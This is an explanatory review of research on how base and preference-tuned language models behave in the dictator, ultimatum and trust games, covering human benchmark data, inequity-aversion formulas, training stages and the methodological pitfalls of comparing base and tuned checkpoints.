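# Altruism and fairness in base and preference-tuned language models: the dictator, ultimatum and trust games

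## What do the three games measure, and what changes when a model is preference-tuned?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it only to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. Nearly all the models the public uses have also gone through post-training, which turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Part of post-training is preference tuning, which trains the model on judgments of which of two answers is better.

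Researchers study altruism and fairness in these models by having them play economic games for imaginary money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the split. In the trust game, one player hands money to a stranger, who may give some of it back. Economists have run the ultimatum game, the oldest of the three, with people since 1982, so there are many human results to compare with a model's choices. Researchers don't yet know how preference tuning affects those choices.

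### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) reproduces a typical version, in which the dictator finds an envelope with ten $1 bills, takes as many as he or she likes and leaves the rest for an anonymous stranger. If the dictator leaves $3 and keeps $7, dictator giving, the share handed over, is 30%. A purely selfish dictator leaves nothing, since the other player cannot retaliate.

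*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 616 experiments and found that people gave away 28.3% of the money on average. The mean across the 94 experimental conditions that Capraro and colleagues collected is 30.6%. In the 41 studies for which Capraro's team had the full distribution, however, 34.7% of choices were to give nothing, 25.9% to give exactly half and 8.5% to give everything. A model that always gives 30% would therefore match the human mean but resemble very few people.

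The mean also varies with the sample. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) analysed the choices of 7,236 adults in representative samples from Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. These dictators gave 43% on average. Half the money was given by 51% of them, nothing by 9% and everything by 8%. They had already played two other games, including one about contributing to a common pot, and they knew that only one task would be paid, so the broader sample may not be the only reason for the higher figure. Still, a model that gives 40% is well above Engel's mean and slightly below this one, so whether it is more generous than people depends on the sample used for comparison.

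Giving also depends on how the choices are worded and which options dictators have. Capraro's team describe six versions of an all-or-nothing dictator game that differed only in the verb used. The share of dictators who made the altruistic choice ranged from 5% when the verb was "boost" to 29% when it was "steal". In another variant, dictators could also take from the partner's own starting money, and across the eight conditions of this kind in the collection, they took more than they gave on average. When Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's meta-analysis in 2014, they overturned only his result on this option to take. He had reported no significant effect, but they found that it clearly reduced giving.

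### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder, who can accept or reject the offer. If the sum is $10 and the offer is $2, accepting leaves the proposer with $8 and the responder with $2, while rejecting leaves both with nothing. A purely selfish responder accepts any positive amount because it is better than nothing, so a purely selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow.

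Neither prediction describes people well. In the first experiment, by Güth and colleagues in 1982, proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 German marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4% and a mean rejection rate of 16.2%. Average offers in individual results ranged from 26%, among 21 participants in Peru who each had $160 to divide, to 58%. Rejection rates varied much more, from zero to 40%. These ranges show differences between groups of players, since the underlying papers seldom reported how much individual offers varied within a group. As a rule of thumb from the wider literature, responders tend to see offers below 20 to 30% of the stake as unfair.

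Rejection rates also depend on how the experimenter asks the responder. In most experiments the responder sees an actual offer, but in others the responder states beforehand the smallest offer they will accept, called the acceptance threshold. Holding the offer and other features of the study constant, Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher under the second procedure. Raising the stakes from the smallest sum in the data to the largest, relative to national income per head, lowered the share proposers offered by less than six percentage points. Their meta-analysis excluded experiments without real money, so its results may not carry over to language models, which are not paid.

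A proposer who offers $4 out of $10 in the ultimatum game may care about fairness, or may be selfish and fear a rejection. Fear of rejection can't explain a dictator's gift, because the recipient has no veto. The gap between 28% in Engel's dictator games and 40% in these ultimatum games roughly indicates how much the veto adds, though the figures come from different experiments with different people. Rejection is easier to interpret, because a responder who refuses $2 in a single anonymous round gives up that money to keep the proposer from getting $8.

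### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness* describes a form in which both players start with $10. The first player, the sender, passes any part of that to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount passed. The second player, the trustee, then returns as much or as little as they want. If the sender passes $5, the trustee receives $15. If the trustee then returns $6, the sender ends with $11 and the trustee with $19. The amount sent is 50% of the sender's money, and the share returned is $6 out of $15, or 40%.

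A purely selfish trustee would return nothing, so a purely selfish sender who expects this would send nothing. Both would keep their original $10, although sending everything would have raised their joint earnings from $20 to $40. Players in the original experiment did not behave this way. Senders passed 51.6% of their money on average and trustees returned about 90% of what senders had invested, according to *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, so senders lost a little on average. Because the investment had tripled, trustees returned only about 30% of what they had received.

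Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) later gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. It found, as Kovacs and colleagues report, that senders passed 50% on average and that trustees returned 37% in the 137 games with usable data. When the transfer is tripled, the sender breaks even if the trustee returns a third, so a 37% return gives the sender back about $1.11 for every dollar sent. In an earlier version of the meta-analysis, which covered 84 replications, study means for the amount sent ranged from 31% to 76%. Individual choices also clustered among the 7,236 adults in the six-country study, who sent 60% on average: 40% of senders passed exactly half, 28% passed everything and only 5% passed nothing. Trustees' returns clustered at the amount that let the sender break even and the amount that left both with equal earnings.

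Studies calculate the second measure, the share trustees return, in different ways. Kovacs and colleagues report that trustees returned 34% "of the available amount" and compare this with the 37% from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis. But Kovacs and colleagues include the trustee's own starting money in the available amount, whereas Johnson and Mislin, at least in the earlier version, divided by the multiplied transfer alone. When senders passed 5 units out of 10, trustees returned 37% of the 25 units they then held, or roughly 9 units, which is more than 60% of the 15 that had come from the sender. The two definitions give the same result when the trustee has no starting money, which *Aging and wisdom* notes is true of many experiments.

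A good part of what the trust game measures as "trust" is willingness to give money away. Kovacs and colleagues had the same people play the trust and dictator games and asked them how much they expected back if they sent 5 units in the trust game. Dictator giving on its own accounted for 12.5% of the variation in the amount sent, and the expected return accounted for 6.6%. They estimated that only about 44% of sending decisions made sense as pure self-interest, given what the sender expected back. All their predictors together, including risk tolerance and personal characteristics, left 82% of the variation unexplained.

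### Altruism and inequity aversion

Two different motives can make a player share, and the games pull them apart. Altruism means placing positive weight on another player's payoff. In the simplest version, which the textbook chapter *Distribution* sets out, a player with payoff $x_i$ facing a partner with payoff $x_j$ has the utility

$$u_i = x_i + w\,x_j, \qquad w > 0.$$

Inequity aversion means disliking unequal payoffs, whether one is behind or ahead. The standard formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999:

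$$u_i = x_i - \alpha\,\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta\,\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

A player's utility is their own payoff, minus $\alpha$ times the amount by which they are behind, minus $\beta$ times the amount by which they are ahead. Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. Usually $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, because people mind being behind more than being ahead.

Take a dictator with $10 who gives away $g$ dollars, up to half. The dictator keeps $10 - g$ and is ahead by $10 - 2g$, so

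$$u = (10 - g) - \beta\,(10 - 2g) = 10(1-\beta) + (2\beta - 1)\,g.$$

Each dollar given lowers the dictator's payoff by a dollar and narrows the gap by two, which is worth $2\beta$, so utility changes by $2\beta - 1$. If $\beta$ is above one half, utility rises with every dollar given until the split is equal. Giving more than $5 would lower the dictator's payoff and leave them with less than the recipient, so they stop there. If $\beta$ is below one half, every dollar given lowers utility and the dictator keeps everything. With $\beta = 0.6$, keeping all $10 yields a utility of 4 and an even split yields 5. With $\beta = 0.4$, keeping everything yields 6 and an even split still yields 5. A dictator with $\beta$ at exactly one half is indifferent between all gifts from nothing to $5.

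The altruist's formula instead predicts giving nothing or everything. A dollar given away costs the player 1 and brings $w$, so an altruist gives nothing if $w$ is below 1 and everything if $w$ is above 1. The three peaks in the human data, at nothing, half and all, can therefore naturally be read as selfish or weakly social players, inequity-averse players and strong altruists. This reading fits only partially, because about 31% of the choices in Capraro's 41 studies lie elsewhere, and neither formula in this linear form predicts a gift of $2 or $3 unless the player is indifferent.

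Rejections separate the two motives more sharply. An altruist never rejects a positive offer, because rejection hurts both players. An inequity-averse responder may. Offered $y$ dollars out of $10, with $y$ below 5, this responder is behind by $10 - 2y$ and accepts only if

$$y - \alpha\,(10 - 2y) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad y > \frac{10\,\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ the acceptance threshold is $2.50. As $\alpha$ grows, the threshold approaches $5 but never reaches it, so no player of this type refuses an even split. Giving in the dictator game therefore depends on $\beta$, while the responder's choice in the ultimatum game depends on $\alpha$, and either can change without the other. Training that made a model more altruistic should raise its gifts and lower its acceptance threshold, whereas training that made it more inequity-averse should raise both.

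The trust game also distinguishes altruism from inequity aversion. A sender who expects nothing back loses a dollar for each dollar sent, while the trustee gains three. An altruist with $w$ above one third sends everything on those terms, even one who would give nothing in the dictator game. An inequity-averse sender who starts with the same amount as the trustee falls four dollars further behind with each dollar sent, and so sends nothing unless some return seems likely. The share a trustee returns depends on the starting money, even when the trustee's preferences stay the same. Suppose the sender starts with $10 and sends $5, which arrives as $15, and the trustee has $\beta$ above one half and so equalizes earnings. If the trustee also started with $10, this requires returning $10, two thirds of the transfer. If the trustee started with nothing, it requires returning $5, one third of the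 transfer.

For a language model, $w$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ summarise a pattern of answers. They don't show whether the model feels envy or guilt, and they may have no stable values if its answers change with the phrasing.

### From base model to preference-tuned model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model to make each actual next token more probable given the text before it. The data are web pages, books, articles and computer code, up to trillions of tokens. If the resulting base model is given the rules of the dictator game, it may continue with a decision, or it may just as well continue with a second exam question or the results section of an imaginary paper, since all of these follow such rules somewhere in its data.

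The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on example conversations that pair requests with the kind of answer the developer wants. Human contractors write some of these answers, and other models generate many of them. The result is the instruction-tuned model.

Preference tuning uses comparisons instead of examples. A human judge, or another AI model working from written guidelines, sees two answers $A$ and $B$ to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model on these verdicts. It gives each answer a score $r$, fitted so that

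$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The developer then has the language model write fresh answers and adjusts it towards high-scoring ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Write $\pi$ for the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_0$ for those of the SFT model, $\sigma$ for the logistic function in the formula above and $\tau$ for a constant that sets how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. For a pair in which the judge preferred $A$, DPO minimises

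$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]\right),$$

which makes $A$ more probable relative to $B$ than it was in the SFT model. RLHF and DPO both learn from the same kind of data, and whatever the judges consistently favour, on purpose or not, can find its way into the model.

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics exercises with a known solution or coding tasks with tests. The model earns reward for passing the check, and the reward does not depend on tone or kindness. Developers vary the order of the training methods and often alternate between them. But when they release the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of one model, each trained from the one before, the three form a matched lineage, and researchers can measure the effect of each step directly.

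Developers don't normally use any of these stages to teach a model how to divide money. Pretraining text includes economics textbooks, papers and blog posts that describe the games, but the model is only trained to predict that text. Fine-tuning and preference data consist mostly of requests for explanations, drafts, code and advice, along with requests that a developer wants the model to refuse. The closest checkable task would be a game theory exercise, where the answer marked correct may well be the selfish one. Developers rarely publish all their data, so it could include a few dictator games. But under the usual training process, if a preference-tuned model splits money differently from its base model, the difference is a by-product of training for something else.

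A preference-tuned model's altruism or fairness in these games may have any of three sources. Harmlessness training rewards answers that avoid hurting or wronging anyone, and a model may extend this to a partner who would otherwise leave with nothing. Helpfulness training rewards serving another person's interests, and a model that has learned to put the user first may also put the other player first. The third possible source is pretraining text, in which people share, refuse insulting offers and repay trust. In that case, post-training would only bring out behaviour the base model had already learned.

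## How can a base model be made to play, and when is the comparison fair?

To find out whether a tuned model's generosity comes from its tuning or from its pretraining text, researchers need to know how the model divided money before tuning. This is hard to measure because base models are not trained to answer questions.

Given the rules of the dictator game and a request for an amount, a tuned model normally replies with an amount. A base model may instead continue the text with another exam question. If it does produce a number, that number is a prediction of what the apparent writer of the text would put there. The likely number is $0 in the answer key of a game theory course, and probably half the money in a story about two sisters. The researcher's wording therefore determines, intentionally or not, whose choice a base model predicts. Post-training largely fixes this, since a tuned model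 writes as a helpful assistant in nearly every conversation.

### Getting a choice

The simplest method is to write the beginning of the answer and let the model finish it. If the prompt ends with "I give the other player $", the model will probably continue with a number. However, those words commit the player to giving something, and "I keep $" might lead to a different split. Human dictators also react to wording, as the all-or-nothing games with different verbs showed.

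A stricter opening gives the model the start of a data record and leaves it to fill in the decision field. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used this method to compare 120 pairs of base and tuned models. When they replaced the record with an unstructured ending, the probability of a permitted answer fell from about 90% to below 10%.

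To measure that probability, researchers read off the model's decision-token probability for each permitted answer, such as "accept" and "reject", before it generates any text. The two rarely add up to 1, since some probability always goes to other tokens, so researchers rescale them. If $D$ is the set of permitted answers and $p(a)$ the model's probability for answer $a$, the rescaled probability is

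$$\hat p(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in D} p(b)}.$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "accept" and 0.36 to "reject". These answers hold 90% of the probability, and the rescaled chance of acceptance is 60%. A model that assigns them 0.006 and 0.004 also has a rescaled chance of 60%, although 99% of its probability is on other responses. Moving 0.002 from "accept" to "reject" lowers the first model's rescaled chance to 59.8% and the second's to 40%. When the permitted answers have so little probability, an extra comma in the prompt could reverse the result. The other 99% may also include acceptances in different words, such as "I'd take it". Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped a pair of models from a game if either put less than 80% of its probability on permitted answers on average. That is sensible, but it selects the base models that most readily answer in the required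 format.

Some models split numbers into single digits, so the probability of "5" as the next token covers $5 and everything from $50 to $59. To get the probability of $50, the researcher has to multiply the probability of "5" by the probability of "0" after it, and by the probability that the number then ends.

Worked examples are another way to show a base model what to do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave base models three question-and-answer pairs before the real question and gave tuned models none. Base models don't reliably follow a bare instruction, and if a model misunderstands the format, its answers aren't evidence about the task. In a money game, though, the examples can supply the answer. If three example dictators each give $50, a base model may give $50 just to continue the pattern. Examples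 from unrelated tasks are less risky, but even their numbers may influence the model. A researcher can vary the example answers over the whole range and check whether the model's gifts change with them.

Researchers can also ask for a short rationale followed by a labelled action, as Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did with both base and tuned models in *Coopshift*. The rationale lets the model work out the payoffs, but it also makes the choice depend on how well the model reasons and what kind of text it has begun to write. If a base model's rationale starts to sound like an economics textbook, the action will probably follow the textbook. Tuning also improves reasoning, so a change in the action needn't reflect a change in how the model weighs the other player's money.

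All the methods that generate text lose some answers. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked eleven base models and their chat versions to forecast how likely an outcome was on a scale from 0 to 100. Each answer had to be a data record containing the number followed by a brief reason. They could parse only 10.6% of answers from the base version of Mistral-Small-24B, against 100% from its chat version. The share was 58 to 63% for the two Llama-3.1 base models and at least 91% for the other eight base models.

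These losses matter if the unreadable answers differ from the readable ones. Cho and Koshiyama report that Llama's failures concerned the format and were unrelated to whether the question asked about a good or a bad outcome, which is some reassurance. But suppose 60% of the answers in a dictator game are readable and average $50. If each unreadable answer stood for some amount between $0 and $100, the true average could be anything from $30 to $70. If only 10.6% were readable, with the same average, it could be anything from about $5 to $95. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve published experiments on language models and found that only four reported the share of invalid answers.

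### How noise can pass for fairness

Imagine a model that understands nothing about the dictator game and picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random. On average it gives

$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + 100}{101} = 50.$$

A model that picks a whole-dollar gift from $0 to $100 at random gives $50 on average, and so does a model that always splits $100 equally. Judged by the average alone, both are far more generous than people, who gave 28% in Engel's collection of experiments. The random model's gifts have a standard deviation of about $29 and equal exactly $50 about once in a hundred plays, while the equal splitter's gifts never vary. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a tuned model from OpenAI, behaved like the equal splitter and gave $50 every time.

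The other games have the same problem. A random sender in the trust game passes half the money on average, as human senders did in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis. A random acceptance threshold in the ultimatum game averages 50, which looks like extreme inequity aversion. Random answers can also pass a consistency test. Cho and Koshiyama asked for the chance of success and the chance of failure separately, added the two and subtracted 100. A perfectly consistent model scores 0, but so does a random one on average. The average of +0.4 for Qwen3-4B, one of their base models, therefore doesn't show whether it answered consistently or at random.

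Noise can also produce a false effect of tuning. Suppose a base model answers at random in a share $q$ of plays and otherwise gives $g$. Its average gift is $(1-q)\,g + 50q$. If tuning removes the noise and changes nothing else, the average becomes $g$, which is a change of

$$g - \big[(1-q)\,g + 50q\big] = q\,(g - 50).$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $g = 20$, the average falls from 35 to 20. Tuning has only made the model play properly, but the fall makes it look more selfish. If $g$ is above 50, the same improvement makes the model look more altruistic.

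Researchers therefore need the whole distribution of answers. They can get it from the token probabilities or by sampling many answers. If they sample, the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, must be above zero. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so a base model that puts 6% on "50" and less on each of dozens of other amounts would answer 50 every time and appear to strongly prefer equal splits.

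A narrow distribution doesn't prove that a model has a preference either. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. A model with that bias could repeatedly give $42 of $100 without considering the other player, and still nearly match the 43% that dictators gave on average in the six-country study.

Changing the payoffs exposes such habits. The table shows what five imaginary dictators would answer, on average, in each version of the game. In the last column, the experimenter triples whatever the dictator gives before passing it to the partner.

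| Dictator | Give from $100 | Give from $80 | Keep from $100 | Give from $100, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any permitted number at random | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Always prints 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always prints 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Always gives half | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Equalizes final earnings | 50 | 40 | 50 | 25 |

Asking for the amount kept exposes a model that always prints 42, because a player who wanted to give $42 of the $100 would keep $58. Only the $80 game, where half is $40, exposes a model that always prints 50. Tripling the gift separates a player who always gives half from one who wants equal payoffs, because a gift of $25 then leaves both players with $75. In every column, though, the random dictator has the same average as the dictator who gives half, so researchers also need to check the distribution of answers.

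When a model chooses between labelled options, it tends to favour certain letters or positions instead of certain numbers. Suppose it picks the equal split 80% of the time when that option comes first and 20% when it comes second. It is favouring the first position, and its choices are no evidence of a preference for equality. Reordering the options reveals this, and testing every combination of letter and position shows which of the two matters. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment with a coordination-free game of matching and mismatching, changes letter and position together, so it can't show how much each contributes. Its 12 prompt variants do keep the results from depending on one wording. Offering options at all can also change behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced free answers with 21 listed amounts, the results changed significantly in 55% of their comparisons across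 four tuned models and five decisions.

Payoffs can vary in two-option games as well. *General Social Agents* (2025) draws on six dictator games by the economists Charness and Rabin. In one of them, the dictator chooses between "Left", which pays the partner 400 and the dictator 600, and "Right", which pays the partner 700 and the dictator 300. In the notation of the previous section, an altruist prefers Right only if $w$ is above 1. If Right paid the dictator 550 instead of 300, any $w$ above one sixth would be enough. That change should make a model choose Right more often if it gives weight to the partner's payoff, but not if it favors the word "Left" regardless of payoffs.

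### Templates, system prompts and imaginary money

Developers train tuned models on conversations in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Base models normally have no such template. If the tuned model plays inside its template and the base model completes plain text, the comparison mixes the effect of the tuned weights with the effect of the different prompt format.

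Giving both models the same plain text removes that difference, but it takes the tuned model out of the format it was built for. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that this could unfairly disadvantage tuned models, and adds a second test that gives 21 of them questions in their own templates. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) adds a condition in which the tuned model keeps its template but gets the base model's phrasing. Shapira and colleagues ran both models in both formats, which is the most informative design.

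Jang and colleagues' results give an idea of how much the prompt format can matter. They told models to draw an answer from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured how far 200 answers strayed from it, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.203 with three worked examples, and the tuned version scored 0.540 in its chat template. In a separate run where both versions got the three-example prompt, they scored 0.198 and 0.459. The gap shrank from 0.337 to 0.261, so the prompt seems to account for a little under a quarter of the apparent effect of tuning. For OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning, the format made almost no difference (0.321 against 0.317), so there is no standard correction, and each study has to run the comparison itself.

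The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, is also part of the treatment. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two versions of the same dictator game whose system prompts differ by one word, "generous" or "selfish". Some templates insert a default system prompt telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, and a researcher who leaves the field empty may never notice. If that sentence appears in only one condition, a study of whether helpfulness training makes models share could mistake the prompt's effect for the effect of training. Assigned identities also affect choices, which changed significantly in 35.7% of comparisons when Wang and colleagues told their models to act as people of a given sex, age or occupation.

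A human dictator who gives away $5 goes home with $5 less, but a model loses nothing, however the prompt is worded. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers can describe a payment rule or instruct models to maximize hypothetical payoffs. In a dictator game, the second option tells the player to keep everything, so the game would no longer measure altruism. *Do Language Models Mix?* avoids this problem by stating earnings in dollars without an instruction to maximize them. The comparison between a base model and its tuned successor can still be fair, since neither has anything at stake. The comparison with paid human players is weaker, and a model's gift of half the money is better read as a statement about what one should do than as a sacrifice.

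### Why the checkpoints have to match

Even with perfect prompts, a comparison can isolate the effect of tuning only if the base and tuned checkpoints come from a matched lineage, meaning they share their architecture and pretraining. A difference under the same prompt then comes from the training in between. A company's successive products may differ in size, pretraining text and every stage of post-training, so if the newer model gives more, any of these could be the reason. Comparing models from two companies has the same problem.

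Cho and Koshiyama's forecasts show that comparing only finished models can be badly misleading. On their scale, a positive score means that a model overrates success and failure taken together. The chat version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B scored +18.7 and that of Qwen3-8B scored +2.1, which alone would suggest that Llama leans much further towards overrating. Before post-training the order was the reverse, with Qwen at +16.1 and Llama at −6.4. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs, so it can't be treated as a single intervention with one effect, and results from one model family can't be assumed to hold for others.

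Matching a tuned model to its base model takes some care. The developers of InternLM2, an open model, released two pretrained versions with 7 billion weights, one of which had gone through additional pretraining. Liu and colleagues checked the documentation and used the version that the SFT model was trained from. If they had used the other version, they would have counted a difference in pretraining as an effect of tuning.

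Even with a full lineage, researchers can't tell what preference tuning would have done without the SFT before it, because each stage builds on the last. They can also only use lineages that developers release. Jang and colleagues used models of 7 to 8 billion weights because clean pairs are available at that size. The companies behind the most capable commercial models generally don't release their base checkpoints.

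## Do tuned models give more in the dictator game?

Tuned models often split the money equally in the dictator game, giving more than people did on average in Engel's collection of experiments. It is much less clear that tuning made them generous, because nearly all the experiments tested only tuned models. The closest thing to a comparison with base models is an early experiment on GPT-3, a model family OpenAI introduced in 2020.

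### GPT-3 with and without instruction tuning

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) rewrites the dictator game as short stories with three options each. In one story, Tom legally owns two corgis and is breaking up with his girlfriend Tina. The question is "What offer should Tom make?" He can keep one dog and give Tina the other (equal), keep both and let Tina visit at weekends (stingy), or give her both and visit them himself (generous). In another story, a project manager can give a colleague 10%, half or 90% of a bonus they earned together.

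Hired writers and one of OpenAI's models wrote the stories. After checks, 101 human-written and 115 machine-written stories remained for the dictator and ultimatum games combined. Contractors had approved the machine-written ones, but Chan's team rechecked a sample of these approvals and judged about 28% of them mistaken.

The models were GPT-3 in several sizes, in both its original and OpenAI's "instruct" versions, and a question-answering system called UnifiedQA. For each story, the researchers computed the probability of each of the three options, given that the model chose one of them. Larger instruct models chose the equal split more often than smaller ones, while the choices of the original GPT-3 models and UnifiedQA hardly changed with size. Chan and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning plays a crucial role. They did not think larger models had simply learned more about fair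 dealing from their training text, because the original models had read such text too and did not show the trend.

This experiment is unusual because the original GPT-3 models are base models. UnifiedQA isn't one, since its developers trained it to answer questions. But a flat trend only means that model size made little difference. Base models that chose the equal split 60% of the time at every size would produce a flat trend, and so would models that picked at random and chose it a third of the time. Chan and colleagues plot the base models' results without giving percentages in the text, and draw their conclusion from the slopes.

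The base models may not have been using the prompt at all, in which case their choices can't serve as a baseline for generosity. Chan's team also told the models to answer as various characters, including a game theorist who cares only about his own material gain. This made the largest instruct model choose the equal split much less often, but the characters had little effect on the original GPT-3 models.

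The instruct models are also not one model at different sizes. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) sets out how OpenAI made the largest of them:

| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | none | none (base model) |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | supervised fine-tuning |
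| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | reinforcement learning from human comparisons |

The supervised stage used answers written by people and model answers that human raters had given the top score. Chan and colleagues placed the three text-davinci models at the large end of their scale, so the rise at that end mixes the effects of size, pretraining and training method. Of the three, only text-davinci-001 starts from the original davinci, and comparing those two would show the effect of supervised fine-tuning, not of preference tuning proper.

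The stories also call for advice on what somebody *should* offer, often to a friend, a partner or a colleague. A model can give that advice by describing what decent people do, without giving up anything itself. In conversations about the stories, text-davinci-003 typically justified its advice by appealing to goodwill, reputation and the other party's welfare. The experiment is decent evidence that OpenAI's early instruct models increasingly recommended equal splits, but weaker evidence about how much tuning changed the recommendation. It provides little evidence about how a model would split its own money.

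### Tokens as stakes

Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to give models a stake in the game. In December 2022 they told each of four OpenAI models that they would buy between 10 and 1,000 tokens to use its services. The model could share any part of this amount with one of the other three models, the experimenter or a charity. The experiment produced 19,820 decisions.

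They also ran a task with no recipient, to see whether the models took tokens when nobody else was affected. In one version the model had to write a large number to get the most tokens, and in the other it had to write 0. A model that just repeats large numbers would succeed only in the first version.

| Model | Took the most tokens when alone | Unreadable answers in the dictator game | Median share given | Answers that gave exactly 1 token |
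|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 18% | 63% | 0.3% | 95% |
| text-babbage-001 | 19% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 65% |
| text-curie-001 | 16% | 5% | 1.0% | 42% |
| text-davinci-003 | 92% | 0.14% | 29.8% | 0% |

Each of the three small models most often answered 1 in the dictator game. This looks extremely selfish, but they may have been copying the number from the prompt, which told them to write a number "between 1 and" the total. Their behaviour in the other task supports this explanation. There, text-babbage-001 gave the best answer in 358 of 978 readable cases when that answer was the large number, but in only 5 of 981 when it was 0. Johnson and Obradovich sensibly concentrate on text-davinci-003, whose gifts clustered at nothing and at half, as human gifts do.

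None of the four was a base model. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 with the same kind of supervised training as text-davinci-001, and text-ada-001 belongs to the same series. Only text-davinci-003 had reinforcement learning from human comparisons, but it was also far larger than the others and had a different starting point, so preference tuning may not explain the jump from 1% to 30%. A base model of the same size might also have given 30%, or might have written "1" like the small ones.

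The recipient also made a difference. The median gift from text-davinci-003 was 32 to 36% when the recipient was another model, 24% for the charity and 22% for the experimenter. Johnson and Obradovich compare this to favouritism towards one's own group. But the wording also differed, because the experimenter promised to use the other model's tokens but to "keep the monetary value" of his own share, which sounds less deserving. Either way, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that helpfulness training makes a model favour the person it is talking to, since the experimenter received the smallest share.

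The stakes were real only in a limited sense, because OpenAI received the money for the tokens and the model could not spend them.

### The comparison that is missing

There appears to be no published dictator-game experiment that compares base and tuned versions of the same model, or at least none that is easy to find. Two large studies of base and tuned models come close. Liu and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, each with a base, an SFT and a further-tuned version, in seven games, including a public goods game and a trust game but no dictator game. Shapira and colleagues covered far more models, but they measured how well the models predicted human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and matrix games. Those predictions don't show how much a model would give, since it could predict that most people will be selfish and still give half itself.

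The evidence on dictator giving comes mainly from tuned models, but the missing experiment would take fairly little compute. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, which looks for internal features linked to giving, includes a short, neutral prompt for dividing $100. Several of the lineages that Liu and colleagues used are small enough to run on modest hardware. The experiment would involve adapting the prompt for the base checkpoints, adding the format and noise checks those models require, and reporting the whole distribution of gifts at each stage.

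### What tuned models give

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave a plain version of the game to eight tuned models from eight companies. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3 70B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. The researchers ran ten neutral wordings of the request ten times each, so every model gave up to 100 answers per condition. They varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, which could be a currency, litres of water or kilograms of rice.

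Most models typically split the amount equally, whatever the condition, and Claude 3 Haiku almost always did. Gemini was much more erratic. It gave away more as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give less, and it was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin". No theory of altruism predicts that last result, so at least part of Gemini's generosity must come from the wording.

The eight system prompts included an empty one, three very short ones and four long ones based on the instructions of commercial chatbots. Replacing "You are a helpful assistant" with another short prompt made little difference except for Mistral's Mixtral model, so that common default did not produce the sharing in the other models. The long prompts had more effect. Those based on DeepSeek and xAI's Grok made GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini clearly more generous, while the Claude prompt had no significant effect.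 The results for the DeepSeek and Llama models are harder to interpret because Einwiller and colleagues list both as shifted by a long prompt and also as stable.

The wording of the requests may have encouraged sharing. One example asks the model to "distribute" the money between itself and a participant, which suggests that both will get some. Human dictators often see similar wording, but they also know that they can keep the money for themselves.

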